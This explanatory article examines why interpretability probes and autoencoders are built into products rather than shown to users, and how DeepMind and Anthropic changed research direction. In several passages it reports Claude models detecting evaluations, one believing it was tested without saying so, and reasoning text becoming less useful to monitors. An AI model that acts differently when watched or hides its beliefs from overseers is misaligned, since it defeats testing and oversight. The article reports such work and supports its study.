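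A probe accurate enough to warn users about wrong answers could usually be used to correct those answers too, so users would need no warning. The company would use the probe to decide which answers get a second look, and nobody outside the company would see its score. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router and Zhang and colleagues' method for stopping a model early work in the same way. This may be one reason such signals are built into products before they appear on a dashboard.

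Companies also use interpretability more to change models than to rate them for users. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion and describes two main lines of work. One extracts scientific findings, such as a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease, from specialised models. The other retrains models by targeting particular parts of their inner workings, which in one application reduced hallucinations, or made-up claims. Developers who can fix a weakness this way have less need to display it. The public displays come from researchers. Monitor shows neurons, and Karny and colleagues' chart shows personality traits, but neither gives a figure for how reliable an answer is.

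### Two teams change course

The people best placed to build a capability dashboard have turned to other problems. Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025, he and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer a model's full mechanism. It now works on specific problems in making artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) turn out well.

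Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's tests, but it had often detected that it was being tested. Without needing an account of how the model works, the researchers subtracted the activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being in a test. Removing the resulting direction made the model behave as if the situation were real, so the tests became informative again.

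Work on sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 improving them on measures such as how accurately they reconstruct a model's activations, and he says he learned little from the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried to use them for specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers didn't know what a model was doing, but simple probes worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes".

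By this standard, a dashboard would need a probe to detect when an answer will be wrong, which should work because that is a known concept, and features, which might help find weaknesses nobody has thought of. But Nanda's team chooses problems that matter for the safety of very advanced AI and that interpretability researchers can solve better than others. A profile of a model's accounting skills would probably meet neither criterion, since it concerns everyday reliability and ordinary testing already produces it.

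One reader criticized the new approach in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The commenter gave the example of Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before they had them. If that is right, fully understanding how models work might eventually produce capability profiles as a by-product, but teams that pursue only short-term goals would never reach that understanding. Nanda replies that researchers easily fool themselves without a concrete task to measure progress. He still leaves room for curiosity, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether an idea has led to anything testable.

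Anthropic's team changed direction for similar reasons. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text looks more promising. The company already uses such tools as the basis for production monitors, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence and fall short of the full scan Amodei hoped for.

One of Lindsey's reasons also matters for predicting errors. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Kirin found that a text reader could match a probe by reading the first few dozen words of a model's reasoning. If models write down less of what they compute, text readers will have less information, and the case for reading activations will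 get stronger.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an introduction for general readers, explains that anyone can read activations translated into text, whereas specialists have to interpret the complicated output of sparse autoencoders and circuit diagrams. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this translation method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The method's training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods.

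A capability dashboard might display a warning such as "unsure whether the column carries a 1", which would be more informative to an accountant than a percentage alone. To measure how reliable that warning is, a developer would need graded answers to count how often the model was wrong when the warning appeared.
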